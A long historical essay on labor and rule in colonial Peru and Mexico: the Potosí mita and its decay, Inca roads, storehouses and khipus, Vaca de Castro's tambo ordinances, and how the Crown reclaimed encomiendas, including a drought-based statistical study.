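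The kurakas chose the men, and in each province a native captain, usually a senior lord, gathered them and took them to Potosí, which could be several hundred miles away. Many brought their wives and children, and llamas loaded with food. At Potosí, officials divided the contingent into three shifts of about 4,500 men and assigned those on duty to particular mines and refining mills. Each shift worked one week and rested the next two, for a year.

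The draft took more from a man than the weeks he was required to work. He worked one week in three, or about 17 weeks in the year. If his turn came every seventh year, this was less than 5 percent of his time. But he could not go home to plant or harvest during his weeks off, so he missed a year of farming, and he spent more time traveling. Between shifts he earned nothing unless he hired himself out, as many men did.

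The law entitled draftees to wages. Toledo set the pay for underground work at three and a half reales a day, a little under half a peso, and prescribed half pay for travel days. Abad and Maurer judge that the wages barely covered subsistence. They also report that overseers commonly physically punished men who missed a production quota. Draftees had no legal right to refuse the draft or to quit once they arrived.

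Toledo organized a separate draft for the mercury mine at Huancavelica, which drew on provinces in the central highlands, including parts of Huamanga. The mills at Potosí relied on this mercury to refine their ore, so a shortage of workers at Huancavelica could reduce production at Potosí. Officials also sent smaller drafts to other mines and to Spanish towns.

These arrangements worked for the treasury. Covey and Dalton put the output of Andean mines at hundreds of tons of silver a year. The historian Jeffrey Cole, whom Abad and Maurer quote, described the Crown's priorities as "Income first, Indian welfare second."

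### How much of the mita was inherited

| | Inca mit'a | Potosí mita |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Farming, herding, building, crafts, war and some mining | Mining and refining silver |
| Place | Mostly the worker's own province, though some people went to Cuzco or the frontier | Potosí, often hundreds of miles away |
| Duration | A turn that varied with the task, about a month in the mines; some assignments were permanent | A year, with one week of work in three, plus travel |
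| Upkeep | Food and tools from the state for work away from home | The worker fed himself from his wages and what he had brought |
| Pay | No wages; feasts, beer and gifts | A cash wage, well below what hired men earned |
| Main beneficiaries | The ruler, the nobility and the state religion | Private mine owners, and the Crown through taxes |

Toledo took over the custom of serving a ruler by turns and the kuraka's authority to say whose turn it was, which were the hardest parts of the system to build. Encomenderos had kept both in use since the conquest. Without that custom and authority, Spanish officials would have had to find 13,500 men every year and force each one to leave home.

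The Inca state had also moved large numbers of workers over long distances. Under Huayna Capac, it assigned about 13,500 people from many highland groups, including the Lupaca, to grow maize in the valleys of Cochabamba, in what is now Bolivia. Toledo's contingent for Potosí was almost the same size. He may have modeled it on the Cochabamba draft, or the similarity could be a coincidence.

But the central draft had ended decades earlier. A man who was 50 in 1573 had been about nine when the Spanish captured Atahualpa, so hardly anyone in Toledo's first contingent could have served the Inca as an adult. They knew rotating labor from their own communities and from working for their encomenderos.

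This makes it hard to attribute the draftees' performance to Inca tradition. *Knowledge Production and Forced Labor* (2023) reports that witnesses at the time and modern historians found drafted men 30 to 50 percent more productive than hired workers, even when the hired workers earned twice as much. Peter Bakewell, a historian of Potosí, suggested that some "old Inca discipline" might have survived in the mita. Punishment is a simpler explanation. A draftee who carried up too little ore risked a beating, while a hired man could leave for another mine, so the higher output may have come more from overseers' freedom to abuse draftees than from any Inca discipline.

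The beneficiary also changed. The Inca state used the labor of the workers it drafted, while at Potosí the state handed draftees to private businessmen at about half the usual wage. That wage replaced the feasts. This was a poor exchange for the draftee if the wage barely fed him, although the cash did help him pay his tribute.

"Inherited" is therefore a reasonable word for the rotation within a community and the kuraka's part in it, but it is misleading for the Potosí draft as a whole, which Toledo designed for a new purpose after a gap of forty years. Abad and Maurer's word, "repurposed", is better, though it may still suggest that Toledo found a working national draft and only had to redirect it to the mines.

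### A fixed quota in a shrinking community

The rule of one man in seven applied to the population at the time of the count. If a community has *N* men who can serve and owes *Q* men a year, each man's turn comes every *N*/*Q* years on average. If officials set *Q* from an inspection and don't update it, the turns become more frequent as *N* falls.

Take a community of 700 men that owes 100 a year:

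| | Men available | Men owed each year | Years between turns | Share of men away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the inspection | 700 | 100 | 7 | 14% |
| Half the men gone, old quota | 350 | 100 | 3.5 | 29% |
| Half the men gone, new count | 350 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Another 50 men leave, old quota | 300 | 100 | 3 | 33% |

The tribute assessments in Mexico had the same flaw, but under the mita, every man who left to escape the draft also brought the next turn closer for those who stayed, which gave them more reason to leave. A kuraka who could no longer find enough men had to call people back before their turn or pay the difference in silver.

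The Incas seem to have handled this better, since their officials reviewed changes in the taxpaying population. But their task was easier, because they never had to run the system through a century of epidemics. Peru's native population kept falling until about 1720, roughly eighty years after Mexico's had begun to recover.

### Flight, silver and substitutes

By 1590, fewer than twenty years after the first draft, men were already commonly leaving their communities to avoid the mita. A migrant became a *forastero*, or outsider, where he settled. The draft and the tribute applied to natives of a community, so Spanish law and custom exempted him from both. People wanted to escape badly enough to give up their claims to land in their home communities. Officials started to record forasteros in their tribute counts in 1645.

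Families with enough money could pay instead of serving. In 1610, according to Abad and Maurer, 25 percent of Potosí's draftees avoided service by paying cash, another 5.1 percent gave a mix of money and work, and 8.6 percent did not serve at all. Only about three-fifths did the full service the law required. Other men hired substitutes. Some parents had their sons baptized as daughters, who would never have to serve, and officials noticed the odd ratios of girls to boys in their surveys.

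The Spanish used the names "silver Indians" and "Indians in the pocket" for men who paid instead of serving. A mine owner was supposed to use the money to hire a replacement, but he could also keep it, and an owner with a poor mine might make more from the payments than from the ore. When an owner kept the money, the draft no longer supplied labor and had become a way to collect money from distant villages for a few men at Potosí.

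Whole communities bargained as well. Parinacochas, a wealthy province, paid extra tribute for an exemption. Tarma won one in the 1750s by helping the Spanish hunt a rebel leader. People in Jauja and Puno refused to report until the Spanish gave in. Jauja held out even after the Spanish jailed its kuraka, and it obtained a permanent exemption.

Mine owners increasingly relied on hired workers. By 1603, draftees made up only 22 percent of the labor force at Potosí. That figure probably understates their importance, because some of the hired men were draftees earning money in their weeks off, and because draftees did much of the work nobody else wanted. Even so, a labor market had developed alongside the draft within a generation.

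In the 1680s the viceroy, the Duke of La Palata, tried to rebuild the mita by drafting one man in seven from a larger population. He ordered a new census of Upper Peru and had authority to extend the draft to the fourteen exempt provinces. He also wanted migrants to serve, which would have ended the main way of escaping the draft. The government could by then count people more thoroughly than Toledo had, but it could not keep them in place. The census caused more people to flee, and in 1692 La Palata's successor abandoned most of the plan.

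### Abad and Maurer on why the draft decayed

Abad and Maurer argue that forced labor in Peru decayed from within, without a revolution or a foreign liberator to end it. Three of the four causes they name weakened both the encomienda and the mita: new settlers competed for workers, native leaders bargained and resisted, and people moved away. The Crown also deliberately weakened the encomenderos, but this affected only the encomienda.

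The settlers mattered because most of them had no share of the draft. A farmer near Cuzco or a merchant in La Paz gained nothing when the state sent men to Potosí, and he might lose workers to it. Settlers lobbied for a share of forced labor and also offered wages to people who wanted to avoid the mines. As towns and farms grew, a man who left his community had more places to go. Forcing him to work became harder, because officials had to find him first and someone else was willing to hide and pay him.

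The draft could not work without native leaders, the kurakas. When a kuraka delivered half his quota and offered silver for the rest, officials had to accept the money or try to round up the men themselves, which they could seldom do. Relying on kurakas had made the draft easy to set up in 1573, but it also made the draft hard to enforce once communities turned against it.

Population decline alone cannot explain why the draft shrank. Abad and Maurer compare the number of men who were supposed to arrive at Potosí each week with the number who did. The actual number kept falling even after the population had stabilized. This is fairly strong evidence that flight and bargaining also mattered.

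Abad and Maurer describe a gradual shift of power from the colonial elite to native workers. Their account fits the numbers better than the experience of those who remained liable for the draft. A man who found work on a farm near a city may well have gained bargaining power, but his neighbors at home had to fill his place in the draft or help pay for a substitute. The Potosí mita also decayed very slowly, lasting almost 240 years, about twice as long as the Inca empire.

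The Spanish parliament at Cádiz abolished the mita in 1812, and a revolutionary assembly in Buenos Aires did the same in 1813. Abad and Maurer call it practically a dead letter by then. That is fair if measured by the number of draftees, and hired workers made up more than 70 percent of the labor force in Spanish America's mines by the late colonial period. But the mita still mattered enough in the 1770s for the future Túpac Amaru II to petition for his people's release from it. In the twenty years before abolition, officials, priests and mine owners in Upper Peru still argued fiercely over whether it should continue. The mine owners fought to keep it because drafted labor and payments in silver could still make the difference between profit and loss.

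## Roads, storehouses and knotted-cord records

Many of the men drafted for Potosí walked at least part of the way on roads that earlier generations had built for the Inca state. Pizarro's soldiers had used the same roads to reach Cajamarca and Cuzco, and had eaten food from Inca storehouses on the way. The Spanish began using the roads, stores and accounts at once, but were much slower to organize the work needed to maintain them.

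### The network and its upkeep

The Inca road system had two main north–south routes, one along the coast and a more important one through the highlands, with many branches. A common estimate of its total length is 40,000 kilometers (25,000 miles). The Incas had no horses or wheeled vehicles, so they built for people on foot and for llamas, with stairways on steep slopes and bridges of braided grass across gorges.

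Way stations called tambos stood along the main roads and provided food and lodging for armies, officials and messengers on state business. They were usually 15 to 20 kilometers apart, according to *De los tambos incas a las tambarrías coloniales* (Chacaltana Cortez, 2016). Sergio Barraza, who edited Vaca de Castro's *Ordenanzas de tambos (Cusco, 1543)* in 2018, argues that the Quechua word *tampu* originally meant a large roofed hall. Spaniards applied the word to any place beside a road where they could spend the night, including provincial capitals.

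Relay runners, or chasquis, waited at huts about a mile and a half apart. Each ran to the next hut and passed on a spoken message, a khipu or a small parcel, so news could travel 150 miles or more in a day. The Spanish kept using runners to carry their letters.

These storehouses stood in rows on hillsides near the tambos and provincial centers. Huánuco Pampa had about 500, and archaeologists have counted more than 2,000 in the valley of Jauja, in the central highlands. The storehouses held maize, potatoes, cloth, sandals and weapons, much of it from state fields and workshops.

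Inca officials supervised this system, but nearby communities did almost all the work as part of their mit'a. They filled the storehouses and staffed the tambos. Among the Yacha, near Huánuco, every hundred households supplied one man to guard the ruler's lodgings on the road. Villagers near a gorge wove new grass cables for its bridge every year because the old ones rotted.

### Living off the stores

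In January 1533 Pizarro's brother Hernando left Cajamarca with a small party to collect gold for Atahualpa's ransom from the coastal shrine of Pachacamac. *Anexos Khipu* (Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas, 2023) lists his stops, using the account of Miguel de Estete, who went with him. On the second day, at a town Estete called Ychora, the local lord and his people gave the Spaniards all the food and carriers they needed. Atahualpa was a prisoner but could still give orders, so the lords along the road may have treated the Spaniards much as they would an Inca party.

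The lords of Jauja kept a record of what such hospitality cost them. Two of their accounts survive in Spanish, as scribes took them down from people reading khipus aloud. One comes from the district of Hatun Xauxa and is available online as the Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de lo que Sulichaque, cacique principal que fue del repartimiento*. It distinguishes what the lords "gave" from what the soldiers plundered. These are its figures for Francisco Pizarro's stay on his way to Cuzco in 1533:

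| | Given by the lords | Plundered by the soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Llamas and alpacas | 13,320 | 29,231 |
| Maize (fanegas) | 12,406 | 21,563 |
| Quinoa (fanegas) | 124 | 2,336 |
| Potatoes (fanegas) | 1,249 | 2,414 |
| Pairs of sandals | 185 | 3,659 |
| Garments of fine cloth | 19 | 2,216 |

Pizarro's men cannot have eaten all this. The maize alone comes to nearly 34,000 fanegas, enough to give about 100,000 people two pounds a day for the roughly two weeks Pizarro stayed. He had a few hundred Spaniards, their horses, and thousands of native servants and allies. The soldiers may have wasted or carried off a great deal, or someone may have converted an Andean measure into the wrong Spanish one. The lords also had a reason to exaggerate, because around 1560 they presented accounts like these to the Audiencia in Lima as evidence of services the king ought to reward.

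The losses of people are easier to believe and more disturbing. The Hatun Xauxa lords also gave Pizarro 589 men and 437 women as servants during this stay, and according to the account, the Spaniards took all of them away. The second account, the Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez*, comes from Guacrapáucar, the lord of a neighboring Wanka district. He reported giving Pizarro 826 people for one journey and losing all of them. When Pizarro later went down to Lima, Guacrapáucar supplied 2,930 carriers and recorded the deaths of 138 men and 232 women.

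The accounts also list the battles these people fought alongside the Spanish against the Incas, but the alliance did not always protect them. According to the Hatun Xauxa account, the captain Alonso de Alvarado took 532 of the district's people toward Cuzco as carriers, bound and in chains. When he met an Inca force, he had the carriers unchained to fight. After they won, he made them pick up their loads again.

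### Who could read a khipu

A khipu consists of a main cord with other cords hanging from it. On most surviving examples, the knots record numbers in base ten, with units near the bottom of a cord and tens, hundreds and thousands above them. To record 863, a khipu keeper tied eight knots in the hundreds position, six in the tens, and a long knot with three turns in the units. An empty space meant zero. Researchers can read these numbers, but nobody has deciphered names or stories from the cords, and scholars disagree about how much of either they contained.

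The keeper, or *khipukamayuq*, also had to know what each number counted, and color and position helped. In the Hatun Xauxa account, the goods come in much the same order at each visit: llamas, fine cloth, maize, quinoa, potatoes, sandals, pots, birds, firewood, fodder, drink and fish. When Alvarado's men received the first chickens in the highlands, the keepers listed them and their eggs just before the partridges. A fixed order let a trained reader identify an item without a written label and let keepers add new goods.

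According to this account, the district sent exactly 863 men to each of several battles, and they were soldiers the district had assigned to war. The figure was probably a standing quota, and the number who turned up on a given day may have been different.

Spaniards were often skeptical of khipus at first. The chronicler Pedro Cieza de León wrote that he doubted them until he visited Jauja in the late 1540s and asked Guacrapáucar to explain one. Guacrapáucar sent for his khipu keepers, who listed what the valley had given the Spaniards since Pizarro's arrival, and Cieza was amazed by the detail.

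To use such a record, a Spanish inspector usually needed a keeper to read it, an interpreter to translate, and a scribe to write down the result. Mistakes could happen at each step. The Hatun Xauxa account, for example, begins with a group of 261 carriers but gives their number as 271 a few lines later. The Spanish text doesn't show who made the mistake.

Inspectors had few alternatives, because in many places the cords were the only record of what a community had paid. In 1572 the people of Sacaca, in what is now Bolivia, sued to recover tribute that their encomendero had collected above the legal amount. Their khipu keepers supplied much of the evidence. The Audiencia of La Plata accepted it but ordered officials to question the keepers again.

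The judges were right to want a check on the khipu keepers, who belonged to the community that was suing. The Inca state had a better check, because a provincial governor kept his own copy of the accounts. Archaeologists have found matching khipus that probably served this purpose. Once the governors had gone, a Spanish judge could compare a khipu with an encomendero's papers, if there were any, but seldom with an independent khipu.

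Guacrapáucar's record had gaps where violence interrupted the counting. His account gives no number for the carriers whom the rebel Gonzalo Pizarro took in the 1540s, because his troops seized them by force. After a raid, the lords might have only a complaint, without the number that an orderly request would have given them to use later in court.

In the 1570s Viceroy Toledo told the scribes of native towns to write down what people had recorded on knotted cords, called khipus. In 1583 a church council in Lima ordered the destruction of khipus connected with native religion. Officials increasingly relied on paper, but communities still used khipus for their own accounts, and some herders did so into the twentieth century.

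### Painted records and porters in Mexico

Painted records in Mexico were easier for an outsider to use than Inca knotted cords. A Spaniard who had learned the number signs could understand part of a tribute page without help, but he needed a native reader for many place names and for anything the painter had left out.

Cortés used paintings as maps as well as to find out which provinces sent gold. When he wanted a harbor, Moctezuma gave him a cloth on which painters had drawn the Gulf coast and its rivers. On his march to Honduras in 1524 and 1525, he followed another cloth map, which people in the Tabasco region had made for him. The painters knew country that was unfamiliar to Cortés, so a map could save him weeks of searching.

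Native towns later used the same skills against Spaniards, as Huexotzinco did in its lawsuit over Guzmán's demands. In the 1550s painters from Tepetlaoztoc, near Texcoco, recorded year by year what their encomenderos had taken. During Valderrama's inspection in the 1560s, native officials in Mexico City submitted paintings of goods and labor that Spanish officials had not paid for. Spanish judges accepted these paintings, usually with testimony explaining them. Nahua notaries had meanwhile learned to write their own language in the Roman alphabet, and written records gradually replaced much of the painters' work.

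Transport in central Mexico depended on porters, called tlamemes, who carried loads on their backs with a strap across the forehead. Bernal Díaz wrote that a porter normally carried about 50 pounds for about five leagues (some 15 miles) before another took over. The Spanish demanded many more porters and often sent them much farther. The Crown began restricting the practice in the late 1520s, but settlers had few other ways to move goods until they had enough mules. By the second half of the century, mule trains and carts carried much of the traffic on the main routes, and porters worked mostly where animals were scarce or the paths were too steep.

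The Spanish had fewer state buildings to take over along the roads of Mexico than along those of Peru. Native merchants had simple lodgings for their own groups, but nothing like a Spanish inn with stables. Barraza writes that Cortés set up inns near the ports and on the trade routes, and that others opened on the road between Veracruz and Mexico City in 1526 and 1527. In 1533 an official added two more, partly to stop travelers from mistreating people who lived nearby.

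### Vaca de Castro's ordinances of 1543

Cristóbal Vaca de Castro, whom the king had sent to govern Peru, traveled from Quito to Cuzco and found most of the tambos on his route burned or deserted. On 31 May 1543 he issued detailed rules for restoring them.

Vaca de Castro thought the empty tambos were the main reason so many native carriers were dying. Under the Incas, he wrote, carriers handed over their loads at the next station or found food in its stores. Now they had to carry their own food on top of the load and walk for days until they reached an inhabited place. He therefore listed the roads travelers could use, the tambos on each, and the communities that had to serve there. His other rules included the following:

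- A rider could take five carriers and a traveler on foot three, and only as far as the next inhabited tambo.
- A load could weigh no more than 30 pounds, and nobody could load a pregnant woman or a mother with a newborn.
- The traveler had to pay each carrier a handful of coca or chili peppers, or some beads, since Peru had no coins.
- Encomenderos had four months to repair the roads and bridges that their communities had maintained for the Incas.
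- Encomenderos also had to station Spanish constables along the roads, each in charge of several tambos and equipped with a scale for weighing loads.

A traveler who took too many carriers lost the extra loads and paid 30 pesos for each person. Chacaltana Cortez adds that guests could normally stay only one night and receive food only twice, unless they were ill.

Vaca de Castro seems to have understood the problem well, but he asked for Inca levels of upkeep without restoring the Inca system that had supported it. A community that served at a tambo under the Incas was fulfilling its labor duty to the state, and state fields supplied much of the food. Now it owed that service on top of what it owed its encomendero. The encomendero had to pay for a constable and a bridge that mostly benefited other people, so he had little reason to do more than the law could force him to.

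The rules had some effect. Cieza thought they left the roads well supplied, at least for Spanish travelers. In 1549 Pedro de la Gasca, the king's representative in Peru, reported that people were returning to villages near the roads and selling food to travelers, which he attributed partly to lighter loads. But Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt had begun the year after the ordinances, and his soldiers took carriers by force. In 1562 a witness from Huánuco complained that tambo service was more work than under the Incas, and said that one station was six days' walk, carrying a load, from his people's homes.

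Vaca de Castro repeatedly claimed to be restoring the order of Huayna Capac, and later writers believed him. Barraza shows that the claim is misleading, because the list covers roads useful to Spaniards traveling from Cuzco and Lima, especially on horseback, and leaves out some Inca stations. It probably includes new stations too, such as Chupas, near the Spanish town of Huamanga. Claiming continuity would have helped justify demanding the work.

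Old assignments could also outlast their purpose. Toledo wrote in 1574 that he had passed an inn with 13,000 people assigned to serve one Spaniard. He explained that the Incas had set the number to supply whole armies. Toledo wanted to make Inca rule look oppressive, so he may have exaggerated. Still, the service lists could be far too large, as he reported, or too small for the new traffic, as Vaca de Castro had found.

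### Why the stores emptied and the roads decayed

Upkeep is easy to neglect because a storehouse can remain useful for years after people stop filling it. Suppose one holds 10,000 fanegas of maize, and each year the local people add 2,000 and the state uses 2,000, so the stock stays the same. If new rulers take 4,000 a year and nobody adds any, the maize lasts two and a half years. If the local people keep adding 2,000, it lasts five. Either way, a captain who arrives in the first year finds plenty of food and no sign that it will run out.

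Jauja's storehouses still held food after fourteen years of passing armies. In late 1547 La Gasca stopped there with the army he was leading against Gonzalo Pizarro. The lawyer Polo de Ondegardo, who was with him, later recalled that they stayed about seven weeks and found more than 15,000 fanegas of food. The storehouses could hardly have held so much unless local people had kept filling them. Guacrapáucar's account of the same visit includes 550 chickens and 200 pigs, so the valley was also supplying animals that the Spaniards had brought to Peru.

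Jauja had lords who wanted Spanish favor and could still organize the work. Elsewhere the system broke down much sooner. According to Chacaltana Cortez, this was mainly because armies on both sides destroyed tambos to slow their enemies, and the Inca officials who ran them probably went home when the empire collapsed. The fighting also damaged the roads. Vaca de Castro reported that people had drowned or fallen to their deaths where nobody had repaired broken bridges and paths.

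Later changes made the roads harder to repair. Epidemics killed many of the people who had maintained them, and the mines and Spanish farms competed for the survivors. Toledo's resettlement moved some communities away from the stretches of road they had looked after. Inca stairways were also awkward for horses and mules, whose hooves and loads wore down surfaces built for people and llamas.

Traffic also shifted, because the Incas had built their network around Cuzco and the Spanish needed routes between Lima, the ports and the mines. In *The Ordinances of Vaca de Castro*, Sieczkowska and Amado Gonzales located the tambos of the 1543 list on a modern map. Some had become towns or cities, and others had been abandoned as the routes changed.

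The tambos that survived often became businesses. In 1560 Cuzco's town council invited people to run them like Spanish inns and told the innkeepers to provide horses or llamas, because the king had forbidden the use of native carriers. Native women often cooked, baked and sold food there. Paying guests gave innkeepers a reason to keep stations open on busy roads, but not on roads that only an Inca army would have needed.

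The bridges show most clearly how little the Spanish could inherit without the labor that maintained it. A grass bridge lasted only a few years without new cables, while a stone storehouse might stand for centuries. One such bridge, at Queshuachaca, south of Cuzco, still exists because the communities around it rebuild it every year.

### The road and living standards today

People who live near the old Inca road in Peru are better off on average than people slightly farther away. Franco, Galiani and Lavado (2021), in *Long-term effects of the Inca Road*, divided the country into 20-kilometer squares and compared the squares the road crossed with neighboring ones. They used household surveys from 2007 to 2017, a 2005 survey of schoolchildren's height, and a 2015 mathematics test taken by more than a million pupils.

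| Outcome | Difference in squares crossed by the road |
|---|---|
| Hourly wages | about 10.5% higher |
| Schooling | 1.6 years more, against an average of 7.4 |
| Children too short for their age | 3.4 percentage points fewer |
| Mathematics scores | about a quarter of a standard deviation higher |

The results changed little when Franco and colleagues adjusted for elevation, slope and rivers, or used squares of other sizes. They suggest that Spaniards settled near the road because it linked the mines to markets, then pressed for schools, more roads and secure property rights there. Squares on the road now have about 18 kilometers more road and 48 more primary schools, and their residents are more likely to own their land.

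But the Incas routed their roads past important towns and productive areas, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, and these places might have done better even without a road. The neighboring squares are a reasonable comparison because they have similar elevation and rivers, but they may not have had equally large or wealthy populations before the Incas came. The squares with roads may have more schools partly because more people live there.

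The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker than the evidence for the basic pattern. Schools, roads and land titles today could be results of prosperity as well as causes of it, and the study has no colonial data on any of them. The road may also have drawn trade and settlers out of the neighboring squares, in which case part of the difference comes from the neighbors' losses. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and figures in its introduction, including a wage gain of 20%, differ from those in its results.

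Even if the road caused the whole difference, the benefits went to people living there centuries later. We learn little from those benefits about the villagers who had to repair the road and carry loads along it in the 1540s.

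## How the Crown took control back from the conquerors

Vaca de Castro could order encomenderos to repair the roads, but he had almost nobody except encomenderos to enforce the order. The king had the same problem with most of his demands on them. They knew their towns better than royal officials did, kept much of the tribute and, as Garfias and Sellars point out, had their own militias. Bernal Díaz, who became an encomendero after the conquest, described joining several campaigns against tax revolts in southeast Mexico. The king needed encomenderos to hold the country, but he did not want them to become hereditary lords.

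The Crown issued its first decrees against the encomenderos in 1523, two years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, but the decrees had little effect. According to Abad and Maurer, Cortés had to travel to Spain in 1528 to defend the encomienda. In 1536 the Crown limited each grant to two generations, but it often made exceptions.

### The New Laws and Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt

In 1542 King Charles issued the New Laws, partly because of lobbying by Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held an encomienda himself. Besides banning native slavery, the laws would have ended the encomienda within about a generation:

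- Nobody could grant new encomiendas.
- When a holder died, his encomienda went to the Crown instead of his heirs.
- Royal officials and clergy lost theirs immediately.
- Spaniards responsible for the recent civil war in Peru also lost theirs.

The civil war was between the followers of Francisco Pizarro and those of Diego de Almagro. Most prominent Spaniards in Peru had taken a side, so an official could have used the last clause against almost any of them. *New Laws of 1542*, an encyclopedia entry, lists that clause as a cause of the encomenderos' anger, along with the bans on inheritance and new grants.

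In Mexico, the inspector sent to enforce the laws agreed to suspend the most unpopular clauses while the colonists appealed to the king. Peru's first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws at once. The encomenderos backed Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's younger half-brother, against him. In 1544 the judges of Lima's new Audiencia arrested the viceroy and put him on a ship. When Gonzalo arrived with an army, they recognized him as governor. Núñez Vela got ashore in the north and raised troops, but Gonzalo's forces defeated and killed him near Quito in January 1546.

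Fordham University's *The Laws and ordinances newly made by His Majesty for the government* describes the conflict as one between "feudalists", who wanted to preserve Old World society, and "regalists", who wanted a strong king. Wikipedia's *New Laws* describes Gonzalo as defending a political structure modeled on that of the Incas. The encomienda he defended did depend on kurakas and Andean labor duties, but the dispute was over which Spaniards would profit from them. Some of his advisers urged him to make himself king of Peru.

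Charles had already given way on the inheritance of encomiendas in October 1545, before the viceroy's death. He then sent Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer, without an army but with the power to pardon rebels. Gonzalo's own naval commanders handed La Gasca their fleet, and encomenderos began to desert. In April 1548, near Cuzco, most of the rebel army changed sides with hardly any fighting, and La Gasca had Gonzalo executed. He then distributed the rebels' encomiendas among men who had joined him. The king had defeated the revolt with the help of other encomenderos, and in return he had let them keep the right of inheritance he had tried to abolish.

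He kept the ban on native slavery, though, and a ban on taking labor as tribute followed in 1549, the year after Gonzalo's execution. Unlike the inheritance clause, the labor ban left families with an income to pass on.

### Corregidores and taxes on tribute

After the revolt the Crown relied more on waiting for encomiendas to expire. When an encomendero's family had no heirs left, or had held the grant for the number of lifetimes the law allowed, the Crown could keep the town and put it under a corregidor, a royal official who governed a district and collected its tribute. The Crown paid him a salary and could dismiss him, and he had no militia of his own. In Mexico the second Audiencia had been appointing corregidores to Crown towns since the early 1530s, often choosing settlers who had failed to get an encomienda.

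In Peru, governor Lope García de Castro began appointing corregidores to native districts in 1565, including districts where encomenderos still had a right to the tribute. The corregidor collected the tribute and passed on the encomendero's share, so an encomendero's family could keep its income while losing control of the people who paid it.

The Crown replaced the encomendero with a corregidor but kept the native officials below him. A town's native governor and his collectors still gathered the tribute from households, then delivered it to a different Spaniard. Historians call government by corregidores direct rule, but from a town's point of view it was less direct than the term suggests.

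Mexico's encomenderos resisted less effectively than Peru's. In 1566 the authorities in Mexico City beheaded two Ávila brothers for plotting to make Cortés's son Martín king. The plotters, who feared that the Crown would not let encomiendas pass to a third generation, never raised an army.

Even so, the Crown needed more than a century to finish taking back control. Abad and Maurer report that in 1610 the Crown declared that vacant encomiendas would revert to it. After protests, it let encomenderos keep them in return for a third of their tribute. By 1631 they had paid only 121,547 of the 700,000 pesos the treasury expected, or about 17 percent. Between 1687 and 1691 the Crown took half of all tribute, supposedly to support the Pacific fleet. It brought the tax back in 1697 for a war with France, kept it in peacetime to build ships to fight pirates, and fined encomenderos who did not pay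 in full.

Decrees between 1718 and 1721 finally abolished most encomiendas. By then the king was taking half the income, so encomenderos had much less to fight for than Gonzalo Pizarro's followers had.

### Population loss and the move to direct rule

The Crown took over some districts within a generation of the conquest and left others to encomenderos for two centuries. Garfias and Sellars argue that much of this difference came from how many native people died in each district.

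In their theory, a ruler who governs through local lords gives them part of the revenue in exchange for keeping order. Salaried officials would eventually bring him more revenue, but he has to pay to set up their administration, and the lords may revolt when he removes them. Commoners may also revolt during the transition, when nobody is firmly in charge. In 1545 one encomendero wrote that merely announcing limits on encomiendas "had increased the insolence of the Indian population". He was not a neutral witness, but the danger was plausible. In *When State Building Backfires* (2022), Garfias and Sellars argue more generally that centralizing reforms make local elites less willing to put down revolts.

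A population collapse changes both sides of this bargain. Survivors have more land and so less reason to rebel, and epidemics break up the networks they would need to organize. The king therefore needs an encomendero less to defend the district. The encomendero also collects less tribute, so he has less reason to resist the king and less money to pay soldiers. He may prefer to put his effort into a farm or a mine.

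The collapse also reduced the tribute the Crown would gain by taking over. Garfias and Sellars argue that the king still had a long-term interest in freeing himself from the encomenderos and building an administration that could collect more later.

To test the theory, they used the geographer Peter Gerhard's histories of Mexico's colonial districts. They estimated each district's native population around 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645 and calculated what share of its encomiendas the Crown had taken by each date. The figures below come from their 2017 working paper and may differ from those in the 2021 article.

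They compared each district with itself over time and subtracted the changes common to all districts, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that between 1570 and 1600 the Crown's share of encomiendas rises from 40% to 70% in a district that loses most of its people, and from 40% to 55% in one that loses few. The first rise is 30 points and the second 15, so the method attributes the extra 15 points to the heavier loss, assuming the two districts would otherwise have changed alike. In simplified form, Garfias and Sellars estimated

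*share* = *β* ln(*population*) + district effect + year effect,

where *β* should be negative if population loss led to direct rule. With other factors included, they found *β* = −0.095. A typical large decline within a district was 0.9 on the logarithmic scale, a loss of about 59% of its people. This went with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the share of encomiendas under the Crown, which averaged roughly half. The estimate is only marginally significant by statistical standards.

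### Using drought to separate cause from effect

A comparison over time cannot show which change caused the other. For example, an encomendero who starved and overworked people would have caused more deaths, and he might also have kept his encomienda longer. Garfias and Sellars therefore looked for deaths that did not depend on how a district was governed.

Garfias and Sellars used outbreaks of cocoliztli, the disease behind the great epidemics of 1545–48 and 1576–81. Outbreaks tended to come when heavy rain followed a severe drought. One explanation is that rodents crowded around the remaining food and water during the drought and infected one another, then multiplied and spread into fields and houses when the rain returned. Tree rings record wet and dry years, so they could estimate the swing from drought to rain in each district around the time of each outbreak.

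Districts with bigger weather swings lost more people, and the Crown took over more of their encomiendas. When Garfias and Sellars used only the population loss that the weather predicted, *β* grew to −0.33. By this estimate, the same 59% loss would raise the Crown's share by 29 percentage points instead of 8, though the conventional 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 53 points.

They offer several reasons for the larger effect. Colonial population figures contain many errors, which usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Cocoliztli also killed an unusually large number of healthy young people, the group most likely to rebel. The weather swings between 1570 and 1600 were strongest north of Mexico City, where mining gave encomenderos other ways to make money.

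The method assumes that the weather affected the encomienda only by killing people. But a drought could also ruin harvests and make an encomienda less valuable even if everyone survived. Garfias and Sellars adjusted for average moisture and its variability in each period, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. The cause of cocoliztli, which some researchers think was salmonella, matters less because the test depends on whether the weather predicted deaths, and it did.

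The evidence that population loss sped up direct rule is fairly good, but the evidence that it did so by reducing the threat of revolt is weaker. Garfias and Sellars did not measure revolts, but assumed that people could organize more easily in districts with fewer languages and fewer towns. They found that population loss had a larger effect in those districts, as the theory predicts. However, only some of these results were statistically significant, and the towns were counted in 1786, long after the events.

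### Yucatán

The encomienda lasted much longer in Yucatán, the peninsula in the southeast. Abad and Maurer date the Crown's first takeovers of private encomiendas there to 1784. When a grant lapsed, the Crown often gave the town to another Spaniard instead of a corregidor.

The theory fits Yucatán well. Its native population stayed relatively dense, and nearly everyone spoke closely related forms of Maya, which would have made a revolt easier to organize. Spanish control was insecure until the mid-1540s. The peninsula had few precious metals and poor soil, and it was far from the main trade routes, so encomiendas remained the chief way to attract Spanish settlers.

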